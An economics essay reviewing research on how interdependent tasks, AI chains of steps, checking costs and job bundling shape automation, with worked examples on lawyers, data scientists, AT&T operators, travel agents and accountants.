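If a firm has to change many things at once, it may put off changing any of them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how this happened at AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business for a century. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch for connecting calls, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or close its last manual exchange until 1978.

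Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By the 1920s they made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, so the firm had a strong reason to automate that task. But it was hard to separate from the rest of their work, because operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were having trouble. The rest of the telephone system was also designed around operators. For example, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a numbered dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire or rebuild its exchanges, change its accounting, get regulators to approve new prices, and teach the public to dial.

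Feigenbaum and Gross model call switching as an "integral task", meaning one that is part of all the firm's other activities. Each activity, such as billing, also has a task of its own. Automating either task saves money, and using the same method for both, manual or automatic, saves more. Suppose an activity costs 1 before any savings, each automated task saves 0.1, and matching methods save 0.15. Doing everything by hand then costs 0.85. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the methods no longer match. Automating everything lowers it to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for the whole conversion first.

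The result resembles Gans and Goldfarb's jumps, but the cause is different. Feigenbaum and Gross hold the quality of the service fixed, so the tasks in their model are connected through cost. The AT&T case is evidence that a narrow task can be hard to remove from a system, but it provides little evidence on whether the qualities of tasks multiply.

Interdependence also explains only part of the delay. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found no real savings, and mechanical switches did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. After that, adoption depended heavily on market size. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so manual switching became unmanageable in big cities long before it did in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent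 of those outside the top 500. AT&T's regulated monopoly is a less convincing explanation, because its regulators' rules rewarded capital investment, and state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took about as long.

In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), Feigenbaum and Gross found that when a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because office and service work expanded. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

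Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use telephone switching as their example of automation that sharply reduces the demand for labour. They contrast it with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who would have more time for the rest of their work and might even be in greater demand. Switching was one of many tasks at AT&T, but it made up most of an operator's job. Its connections to the rest of AT&T's work delayed the operators' replacement but did not make their own remaining tasks more valuable.

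### Which professional outputs multiply

Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* separates jobs that follow Kremer's formula from "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Professional work includes both, often in the same office. When a law firm checks 500 leases for renewal dates, a missed date spoils the result for only one lease, and two average reviewers can get through as much as one very good one. But a mistake in the clause that limits a client's liability can cost more than the deal was worth. Similarly, misreading one letter in a history based on forty can do little damage, unless the argument depends on that letter.

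Imas and the co-author think that the quality of different tasks multiplies in most real jobs, and their examples include a cook, a drummer and a programmer whose code only partly works. Exceptions are easy to find, however. Companies often sell software with known bugs. In one of Kremer's own examples, slightly flawed garments sell at half price, so the flaw lowers quality to 0.5 rather than to zero. The important thing about any task is how much doing it badly can lower the value of the whole, which a list of tasks does not record.

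Checking the work along the way also limits the damage. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. A bad assistant therefore wasted a canvas and the assistants' time, but not Rembrandt's. Similarly, a lawyer who catches a machine's bad clause before sending the document loses only some time.

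Kremer's formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. If three tasks each succeed 90 percent of the time, all three succeed 73 percent of the time when their failures are unrelated, but 90 percent of the time when they always fail on the same difficult contracts. An AI system that misunderstands a deal may get the reading, the drafting and the advice wrong together, in which case multiplying its success rates would exaggerate the harm.

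### Pay when the last bottleneck goes

The lawyer's pay rose in the example because a person still had to do one of the tasks. As the machines improve, the firm gains another option, which is to automate that task as well. At quality 0.8, the lawyer and two machines produce 0.64, while three machines produce 0.51. Keeping the lawyer is worth the extra 0.13 of output plus the 0.10 saved on a third machine, so the firm would pay at most 0.23. With the price of a contract held fixed, the limit on pay changes like this:

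| Machine quality | Most the firm would pay the lawyer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (no machines used) | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 |

The lawyer's pay peaks when a firm without a lawyer can first cover its costs. At quality 1.0, the lawyer adds nothing to output and is worth only the rent of a machine that does the same task. Gans makes this point more cautiously, arguing that once full automation is credible, the effect on wages is "less predictable" because the worker may be contributing more while the firm also has a better alternative.

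*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes the same change for a whole economy. While some tasks still need people, an extra hour of labour is worth α × Y / l, where Y is output, l is hours worked and α is the weight of the tasks that need people. Pay then grows with output. Once machines can do everything, an hour is worth A × κ, where κ is the computing power needed to replace it and A is what a unit of computing power produces. That amount stays the same as the economy grows. A great deal therefore depends on whether any bottleneck is permanent. Autor also cites work by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which labour's share of income approaches 100 percent if some tasks permanently require people.

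Firms also have a particular reason to automate a worker's last remaining task. Imas and a co-author imagine a $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the whole salary if that task was the only one left. A reader of their essay concluded that people in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

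Workers may not gain from automation even when they are still needed. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) considers a firm that does not know which tasks its workers prefer. If this matters little to the firm, tasks are substitutes, and automating one reduces the surplus that workers generate. If it matters a lot, tasks can become complements, so that automating one raises that surplus. Whether two tasks are complements can therefore depend on how the firm manages its workers as well as on the work itself.

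### Do exposure scores overstate displacement?

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements". Their model shows that this can happen, but only under further conditions. In the first version of the lawyer example, a machine took over one task in three and output doubled. If output is the number of usable contracts, and clients want no more than before, the firm needs only half as many lawyers. An exposure score of 33 percent, read as a forecast of job losses, would then be too low.

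An exposure score can also understate the risk to a job when firms automate in jumps. A job with two of its three tasks exposed scores 0.67, but the whole job is lost if the firm then finds it worthwhile to automate the third. For this reason, Imas and a co-author worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Consultants have more exposed tasks, but a truck driver's job is mostly driving. The comparison is plausible, but it depends on counting driving as a single task, and someone else could divide it into navigating, reversing, watching for hazards and so on.

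*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) makes the criticism more carefully than Gans and Goldfarb do. It says that averaging task scores "may" wrongly imply that tasks simply add up, so occupations with equal scores may fare differently. Demirer and colleagues give another reason for such differences. If AI already does the surrounding steps, a firm may also give it a step that people do better.

Some evidence suggests that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks, as well as on the average. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to AI across firms and occupations from 2010 to 2023. Higher average exposure reduced demand for an occupation's labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offset some of the loss, because workers could shift their effort to the others. Overall effects on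 employment were modest, since firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more labour elsewhere. The offset doesn't show that the qualities of tasks multiply, because workers could shift their effort either way. Most of the period also came before today's language models.

Gans wants researchers to test for the focus mechanism by recording how long people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, and how well they do the tasks that remain.

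## Sequences of steps and the cost of checking AI output

The order of tasks makes no difference in Gans and Goldfarb's model. The formula gives the same output even if a lawyer negotiates first and reads the draft last. Demirer and colleagues instead study work made up of units that must be done in sequence, which they call steps. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if AI does it and passes the result to another AI step without a person checking it.

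Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question (step 1), finds the data (step 2), builds the analysis (step 3), drafts a report (step 4) and presents the findings (step 5). Suppose the data scientist asks AI for the report, and AI finds the data and runs the analysis to produce it. If the data scientist checks only the report, steps 2 and 3 are automated, step 4 is augmented, and steps 1 and 5 are manual. Steps 2 to 4 form an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. A single AI step that a person checks is a chain of length one, so an AI step can go unchecked only in a longer chain.

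### One check for several steps

If any step in a chain fails, the worker has to start the chain again. The expected time is therefore

time for a chain = time to prompt AI and check the last output / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where q is the probability that AI succeeds at a step. The probabilities multiply, as the qualities do in Kremer's formula. If half of all attempts fail, for example, the worker needs two attempts on average and spends twice the checking time.

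Suppose prompting and checking take 10 minutes for any step, and AI succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time. The data scientist can do step 3 by hand in 8 minutes but would need half an hour for step 4.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 by hand | 8 | 8 |
| Step 3 by AI, with its own check | 10 / 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Step 3 by hand, then step 4 by AI | 8 + 10 / 0.9 | 19.1 |
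| Steps 3 and 4 as one chain | 10 / (0.9 × 0.9) | 12.3 |

On its own, step 3 is faster to do by hand. But if AI is going to write the report anyway, including step 3 in the chain adds only 1.2 minutes. The data scientist already has to check the report, so the extra time comes only from a higher risk of having to start again. In the model's terms, step 3 goes directly from manual to automated, and the time it would take to check it separately isn't counted. AI's success rate at step 3 could fall to about 58 percent before the chain stopped saving time, even though using AI for that step alone would then take more than twice as long as doing it by hand.

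Here, the connections between tasks lead to more automation, even of steps that people do better than AI. People often cite these connections as a reason AI will take over less of a job than a task list suggests.

Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme case. A person needs 25, 6 and 8 minutes for three steps, and AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. Checking takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the third to AI, and the work takes 35.4 minutes. Giving AI all three steps as a single chain takes 15.6 minutes, even though AI usually fails at the middle step. Chaining the middle step to the third alone would not be worthwhile. The firm gives the middle step to AI because the chain could not otherwise include the first step, which takes the longest.

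Very long chains are wasteful, however, because AI rarely gets through them without a mistake. If each check takes 10 minutes and AI has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right, a chain of twenty steps takes 82 minutes on average. Splitting it into two chains of ten, each with its own check, reduces the average to 57 minutes.

### Scattered steps and sudden changes

A firm gains more from chains when the steps AI is good at are next to each other. For example, a job might have two easy steps (8 minutes each by hand, 6 to check, 70 percent AI success rate) and two hard ones (6 minutes each by hand, 3.5 to check, 30 percent success rate). If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure score would be the same for either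 order.

The fragmentation index measures this scattering. Imagine someone who could foresee which steps AI would get right at the first attempt. They would give AI each unbroken run of successes with a single check, and deal with every other step separately in whichever way was cheaper. The index is the expected cost of that plan. If every check takes one unit of time, and no step is quicker to do than to check, it equals

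Σ (1 − qᵢ) × min(mᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁ × qᵢ

where mᵢ is the time step i takes by hand. Only the last sum depends on the order. Suppose AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at two steps and 10 percent of the time at two others. The last sum is 0.27 if they alternate and 0.91 if the good ones are together, so grouping them saves about two-thirds of a check. The index is a rough guide. Under these conditions, Demirer and colleagues prove that it lies between a quarter of the firm's lowest possible cost and one and a quarter times that cost.

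Chains of steps also explain why better AI might change little for a while and then a lot. In another example, a person takes 6 minutes to do a hard step and then 8 minutes to do an easy one. Checking AI's work on the easy step takes 4 minutes. AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes |
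|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | AI does both in a chain | 4.0 |

Raising quality from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 1.3 minutes, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 saves 6.4. The firm switches to the chain at about 0.92, when AI still fails at the hard step more than half the time. Below that level, AI's progress at the hard step has no effect on the firm. Demirer and colleagues compare this to steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. The example holds the worker's job fixed, but over longer periods firms could redraw the boundaries between jobs.

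### Three tests of the model

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure study to identify which steps AI could do. To identify which steps people were using AI for, they used Anthropic's data, which matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks and put AI use at 13 percent of tasks. They also needed the order of the steps, which O*NET does not record, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put the tasks of each of 872 occupations in the most reasonable order.

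They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had documented in order. The catalogue has no information on AI, so they matched each step to the most similar O*NET task. Only 15 percent of the steps matched closely enough, and they counted the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done by it.

| Prediction | O*NET occupations | Business processes |
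|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orderings |
| AI is likelier to do a step if it does the one next to it | 11 percentage points likelier, or 4 to 6 with controls | Too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does less where exposed steps are scattered | No detectable effect | Share of AI steps lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scattering |

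The second test compared similar tasks in different occupations. An effect of 4 to 6 percentage points is considerable when people use AI for only 13 percent of tasks. With the same controls, AI use two steps away had no detectable effect, which is consistent with runs being so short.

The third result has changed since the first version of the paper, in which Demirer and colleagues reported a significant effect of scattering among O*NET occupations too. In that version, from February 2026, their main measure of scattering counted tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software, but their control for exposure left those tasks out. Some of the effect may therefore have come from how much of an occupation was exposed rather than how its tasks were arranged. The October version uses the same tasks for both measures, and the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. For the business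 processes, the estimate is negative however strictly the researchers match steps to O*NET tasks, but its size ranges from 0.11 to 0.63.

Using a language model to order the tasks is a weakness, because the model might just group tasks by subject. If people use AI for similar tasks, this grouping would create runs of AI steps even if the real work had none. To test the orderings, Demirer and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini shuffled steps from the documented business processes. It put 70 percent of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24 percent of cases. It got 79 percent of pairs right when they compared its orderings with the event logs of eight real processes, including traffic fines and hospital care for sepsis.

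The orderings therefore contain information about sequence, but they could also group tasks by subject. The business processes avoid this problem, though their runs are only slightly longer than chance would produce. Even if the order were recorded perfectly, people may use AI for neighbouring steps because those steps tend to be similar, and still check each one separately. The Claude data show what people used AI for, but not whether they saved a check by doing several steps at once.

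### When mistakes don't show in the final output

The formula for a chain assumes that someone who checks the last output can tell whether every earlier step succeeded. The data scientist would probably notice an impossible sales figure in the report. But if AI had left out one region's sales, the report might look normal.

Suppose that mistakes in step 3 never show in the report. The data scientist then accepts any report in which step 4 went well. The chain takes 11.1 minutes instead of 12.3, but one report in ten rests on a faulty analysis. Checking both steps, at 10 minutes each, would increase the time to 24.7 minutes, and it would be better to do step 3 by hand. The chain is worth keeping only if the extra check takes less than about five and a half minutes.

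Interpretive work often has this problem. Suppose a historian asks AI to transcribe a box of letters, pick out every mention of a strike, and summarise them. The summary won't show that a date was misread or a letter overlooked. To be sure that nothing is missing, the historian has to read the letters, which is the work AI was supposed to save. A lawyer with an AI summary of a long contract has the same problem. The chain in the extreme example above saves so much because nobody spends 25 minutes checking the first step. But a step may take that long to check because its mistakes are hard to see.

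Other interpretive steps are much quicker to check than to do. A lawyer may need hours to find a court decision that supports an argument, but only minutes to confirm that the decision exists and is relevant. Checking the transcription of one letter against a photograph of the letter is also quick. In both cases, the person can see everything they need to judge the output. It is much harder to check that AI has not missed a better decision or a more important letter.

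### How long checking takes

The most detailed figures on checking time come from a test of AI on professional work in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated that the tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, while reviewing a finished piece of work took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, but reviewers preferred its work to an expert's only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and asks for another until one is good enough, the expected time follows the same formula as a chain:

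(4.5 minutes for AI + 109 minutes for review) / 0.39 = 291 minutes

Asking the AI repeatedly makes the expert 1.39 times faster, not 90 times. Trying once and then doing any failed task by hand makes the expert 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose work reviewers preferred only 12.5 percent of the time, asking repeatedly takes more than twice as long as doing the work without AI.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic. They count an output as a failure unless the reviewer preferred it to the expert's, even though reviewers most often described GPT-5's losing outputs as acceptable but subpar. The reviewers were also comparing several pieces of work, which may take longer than an ordinary review. Today's models are also much better than GPT-5. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review time limits the speedup. Even a perfect, instantaneous AI would make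 this way of working only 404 / 109 = 3.7 times faster, unless reviewing also became quicker.

Doctors' experience suggests that good AI drafts do not necessarily save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), which covered just 24 cases, physicians changed only about 8 percent of the drafts' content but reported no significant time saving because they still had to verify everything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

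Sometimes the person also has to add material that the AI's draft lacks. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors spent about 46.5 hours writing and curating a report on climate change with an AI assistant. An AI-generated draft had 26 references, and the final text had 67.

Other people hardly check at all. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people looking for faults in generative AI submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One of them admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured how long job applicants took to submit a cover letter after asking AI to write it. Among the weaker writers, 68 percent averaged less than a minute, compared with 51 percent of the stronger ones. A poor cover letter does an applicant much less harm than a wrong diagnosis does a patient, so a quick look may have been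 sensible.

### How many mistakes get through

Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, but speech recognition only transcribes what somebody said. Clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note in simulations, and omissions were particularly hard to spot because the reader had to notice what was missing.

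An experiment with management consultants suggests how much accuracy people may give up for speed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo sets out the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 |

Lijo calculates that AI was worth using here only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. The results do not show whether the consultants checked carefully and missed the mistakes or barely checked. The results also provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because of how the researchers chose the task.

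Lijo also models how long a worker should spend checking. Longer checks catch more mistakes, but each extra minute helps less. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find a mistake if there is one, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with it later if it gets through. The worker should then check until the chance of a remaining mistake is about 0.85 percent. This takes about 12 minutes if AI makes a mistake in 10 percent of drafts, and less than a minute if the rate is 1 percent. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until AI makes mistakes so rarely that checking is no longer worthwhile.

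If the worker believes the error rate is 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, mistakes get through in about 8.5 percent of drafts. The worker saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the extra mistakes turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

A firm could try to avoid this by having a second AI do the checking, but that AI may check too little if it is told that errors are rare. Lijo tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on short briefs of nine financial figures, some with a planted mistake. When told the true error rate of 30 percent, it let no mistakes through. When told the rate was 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs still contained a wrong figure at the end. It corrected every mistake whose source it looked up, so the errors remained because it checked too little. The test covered one model on one kind of task and is not direct evidence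 about people.

In the same study, the AI that normally wrote the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts, so reviewing them only added to the cost. But before a firm can safely stop checking, it needs 352 drafts in a row without a mistake, all on the same kind of task, to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. It also needs to know what counts as a mistake, which is easy for a company's revenue but much harder for professional judgements. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare pieces of work in their own field, the experts agreed only 71 percent of the time.

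## What it costs to take a task out of a job

Firms rarely hire a separate person for every task. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, attributes this to the cost of coordinating specialists. People who specialise get better at their part of the work, but somebody has to fit the parts together, which costs more as the number of specialists grows. A firm should stop dividing the work when another specialist would add more to coordination costs than to productivity.

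Suppose one lawyer needs 12 hours for a large contract. Specialists are quicker, so two lawyers who split the work need 9 hours in total, three need 7.5 and four need 7. But they also spend time explaining the deal each time the work changes hands. This is a hand-off cost, the time and information lost when work passes from one worker or machine to another.

| Lawyers | Total hours if a hand-off takes 15 minutes | If it takes 1 hour | If it takes 4 hours |
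|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.25 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 10 | 19 |

The firm should use four lawyers if each hand-off takes 15 minutes, three if it takes an hour, and only one if it takes four hours. An AI system that reads contracts is in effect another specialist, so the firm has to weigh its speed against the time its hand-offs take.

### When AI takes a task and when it only helps

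*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) applies this trade-off to a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do that task alone, leaving the worker with the other. A job is a weak bundle if removing the task costs the firm little and a strong bundle if it costs a lot.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. A lawyer who costs $120 an hour spends two hours reading a draft contract and two hours negotiating. With AI's help, the reading takes one hour. AI could instead do all the reading, but the lawyer would then need extra time to brief it and learn what the draft says. Either way, the AI costs $10.

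| Arrangement | Lawyer's hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | $480 |
| AI helps the lawyer read | 3 | $370 |
| AI reads alone, separation takes 15 minutes | 2.25 | $280 |
| AI reads alone, separation takes 2 hours | 4 | $490 |

The firm should take the reading out of the lawyer's job only if separating it takes less than the hour the lawyer would still spend reading with AI's help. If better AI help cut that hour to 15 minutes, separation would have to take less than 15 minutes. So as AI gets better at helping the lawyer read, the firm can have less reason to take the task away.

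AI can remain an assistant for a long time. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who keeps the same job and chooses how much of the day to spend supervising AI. AI is worth using only if an hour of supervision produces more than the worker could in an hour of doing the same mix of tasks alone. Even that may not be enough, because a lawyer whose clients need no more research memos gains little from a tool that writes them ten times faster. A useful tool may also be worth using for only part of the day, because each extra memo is worth less than the last and supervising takes time away from negotiation.

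Employment then depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the firm passes all its savings on to clients. In the weak bundle, where separation takes 15 minutes, the price falls by 42 percent and the lawyer's time per contract by 44 percent. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 (a 1 percent price cut raises orders by about 0.5 percent), orders rise by 31 percent and total hours fall by 26 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, total hours rise by 26 percent. Garicano and colleagues likewise find that weak-bundle jobs suffer the usual losses from automation only when demand is inelastic enough.

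Garicano and colleagues conclude that strong bundles protect jobs and workers' share of revenue. In this example the protection is only partial. With AI as an assistant and an elasticity of 0.5, total hours still fall by 15 percent, because each contract takes three hours instead of four. Hours would fall less if the lawyer spent the saved hour negotiating more carefully, which is closer to the improved performance they have in mind.

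The effect on pay depends on which task is removed. According to Markus' Academy's talk summary *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano regards unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, AI takes more of the tasks and leaves "shells" of jobs that many more people can do, so pay falls. But David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* that pay can also rise if the lost task was one of the easier ones. An accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping disappears may be left with exceptions and client problems. Fewer people can do that job, and those who can may earn more. Removing the hardest task lets less expert workers in and pushes pay down.

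### What makes a job hard to divide

Garicano's essay *The task is not the job* gives three reasons why separating a task may be expensive: firms cannot predict which tasks a customer will need, doing one task makes a worker better at another, and nobody can tell how much each task contributed to the result.

The essay's example of unpredictable demand is customer service. A caller may report what seems to be a routine bug but turns out to be a serious problem with the account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a leading customer service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed people to recognise what customers were not saying outright, and to prevent the kind of conversation that ends up on social media. A senior manager said that separating these tasks from the routine ones would mean switching often between AI and people, and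 that "the coordination cost would be too high".

Unpredictability alone does not make a bundle strong. Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to handle any call. If AI answers first and passes on the 30 percent of calls it cannot handle, and the person needs five extra minutes to catch up on each, the average call takes 4.5 minutes of human time, less than half of what it took before. The company would save no time only if at least two-thirds of calls needed a person. So the job stays whole only if hard calls are common, catching up is slow, or a few badly handled calls do a lot of damage. The Hangzhou manager may have been right about all of these, but this is one manager's judgement about one company.

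Spillovers between tasks, such as the lawyer negotiating better after reading the draft, are the most familiar of the three reasons. They are a direct failure of separability. A firm can have trouble predicting demand or assigning blame, the other two reasons, even when anyone could do each task equally well.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the measurement problem, which is that when several people produce something together, it is hard to tell what each person contributed. If a client loses money on a contract, the person who read it might have missed a clause, or the negotiator might have made a concession they should have refused. If one lawyer did both jobs, the client does not have to know which it was. But if a software company read the contract and a law firm negotiated it, each could blame the other.

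### Who signs and who can be sued

Garicano's essay connects this problem with liability. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, banks, regulators and clients will want someone to hold responsible. An accountant who signs an audit that lenders and the US Securities and Exchange Commission rely on can be held liable if it is wrong, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index counts a duty like the accountant's as an accountability barrier.

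Requiring a human signature can keep a person in the process without keeping many people employed. If one accountant can responsibly sign 20 audits a year, and AI does enough of the preparation that the same accountant can responsibly sign 60, the firm needs a third as many signatories for the same number of audits. The size of the reduction depends on what the accountant must do before signing. Each accountant can handle many more audits than before if they only have to look over a summary, but not if they have to understand the client's business and examine the evidence.

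Liability also depends on law and contracts, which can change even if the work does not. A software supplier could promise to cover losses from its product's mistakes, or a legislature could let an approved system issue a document that now needs a professional's signature. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain the standing to take responsibility, but points out that AI has no equivalent of company registers, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony, which took centuries to develop. Liability is therefore a good reason to expect professionals to remain involved for now, but a weaker one to expect their tasks to stay together.

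### Travel agents, accountants and bookkeepers

Travel agents are Garicano's main example of a job that lost its weak part. Online booking made it easy to find and buy flights without an agent, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano, who takes these figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, argues that the remaining agents earn more because machines now do the routine work while agents handle planning and luxury travel.

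The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* page lists 61,500 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $50,160, close to the $50,980 median for all occupations. The Bureau expects almost no change in employment by 2035.

But the rise in average earnings does not show that any particular agent gained. Suppose an agency has five agents who earn $35,000 and five who earn $55,000. If the first five lose their jobs, average pay rises from $45,000 to $55,000 without anyone getting a raise. Some of the agents who stayed may well have moved to better-paid work, but these averages do not show how much of the rise came from that and how much came from low earners leaving.

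It is also unclear whether the machine removed tasks from the job. The Bureau's list of what travel agents do still includes finding fares, calculating costs and booking flights and hotels. Customers may now book simple *trips* themselves on websites, while agents still do all the tasks for customers with complicated ones. A firm can often divide customers this way even when dividing the work on any one customer's case would be expensive.

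Garicano starts from Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that accountants had a 94 percent probability of automation. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of accountants and auditors to rise 5 percent, from 1,579,800 jobs in 2024 (*Accountants and Auditors*) to 1,652,600 in 2034 (O*NET, *National Employment Trends*). Garicano contrasts accountants with the clerks who record transactions and reconcile ledgers. The Bureau expects employment of these clerks to fall 6 percent, from 1,532,400 in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, because software lets fewer people do the same work (*Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*).

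| | Accountants and auditors | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay, 2025 | $83,680 | $50,670 |
| Usual education | Bachelor's degree | Some college, no degree |
| Projected change in jobs | +72,800 (2024 to 2034) | −85,600 (2025 to 2035) |

Garicano reports the official figures correctly, but they are weak evidence for the theory because both changes are only projections. Accountants also differ from clerks in education and legal protection, not just in how their tasks fit together. The Bureau expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and give more advice, so the software that reduces their number may also make their jobs harder to divide.

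A more basic problem is that nobody has measured the cost of separation in these occupations. If an economist calls accounting a strong bundle because accountants survived, and bookkeeping a weak one because clerks did not, no outcome could prove the theory wrong. To test it, someone would have to estimate separation costs before AI arrived and then see which jobs lost tasks. According to Markus' Academy, Garicano concedes that good research is lacking on which bundles will survive.

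### Firms can redraw the boundaries of jobs

The discussion so far has treated the original job as fixed and covered whether AI can remove something from it. But firms chose to group those tasks together, and AI can change their reasons for doing so.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms group tasks into jobs. Tasks differ in how much expertise they need, and a job's wage depends on its most expert task. A firm that gives easy tasks to an expert wastes expensive time. If it gives them to someone else, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what came before. Firms set job boundaries where these two losses balance.

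For example, a senior lawyer who costs $200 an hour spends two hours reading a contract and two hours negotiating it, for a total of $800. A junior lawyer who costs $80 an hour could do the reading. That would cut the total to $560, but the senior lawyer would then need 90 minutes to learn what the junior lawyer had found, which would raise it to $860. The firm therefore keeps both tasks in one job. If AI could turn the junior lawyer's notes into a briefing that the senior lawyer can absorb in 30 minutes, dividing the work would cost $660, and the firm would split the job.

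People still do all the reading and negotiating. AI has only made it easier for them to pass on context. An exposure score for reading or negotiating would miss this change, and so would a forecast that treated the job as a strong bundle because its tasks used to be hard to separate.

Gans finds that when a machine takes over a task, the effect on the job depends on what is needed to operate the machine. If it has standard inputs and outputs, so that anyone can run it, the job splits. If the operator needs to know the context, the person who knows it may end up with a broader job. For example, a contract-reading tool might work well only for someone who knows what the client wants. Gans shows that jobs below the most expert one broaden in this way, assuming the number of different jobs stays the same.

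Gans describes how a strong bundle can also preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. If AI makes a senior lawyer fast enough at reading, for example, the firm may keep the senior job and stop hiring juniors to read. Someone who looked only at senior lawyers would conclude that AI had helped people rather than replaced them.

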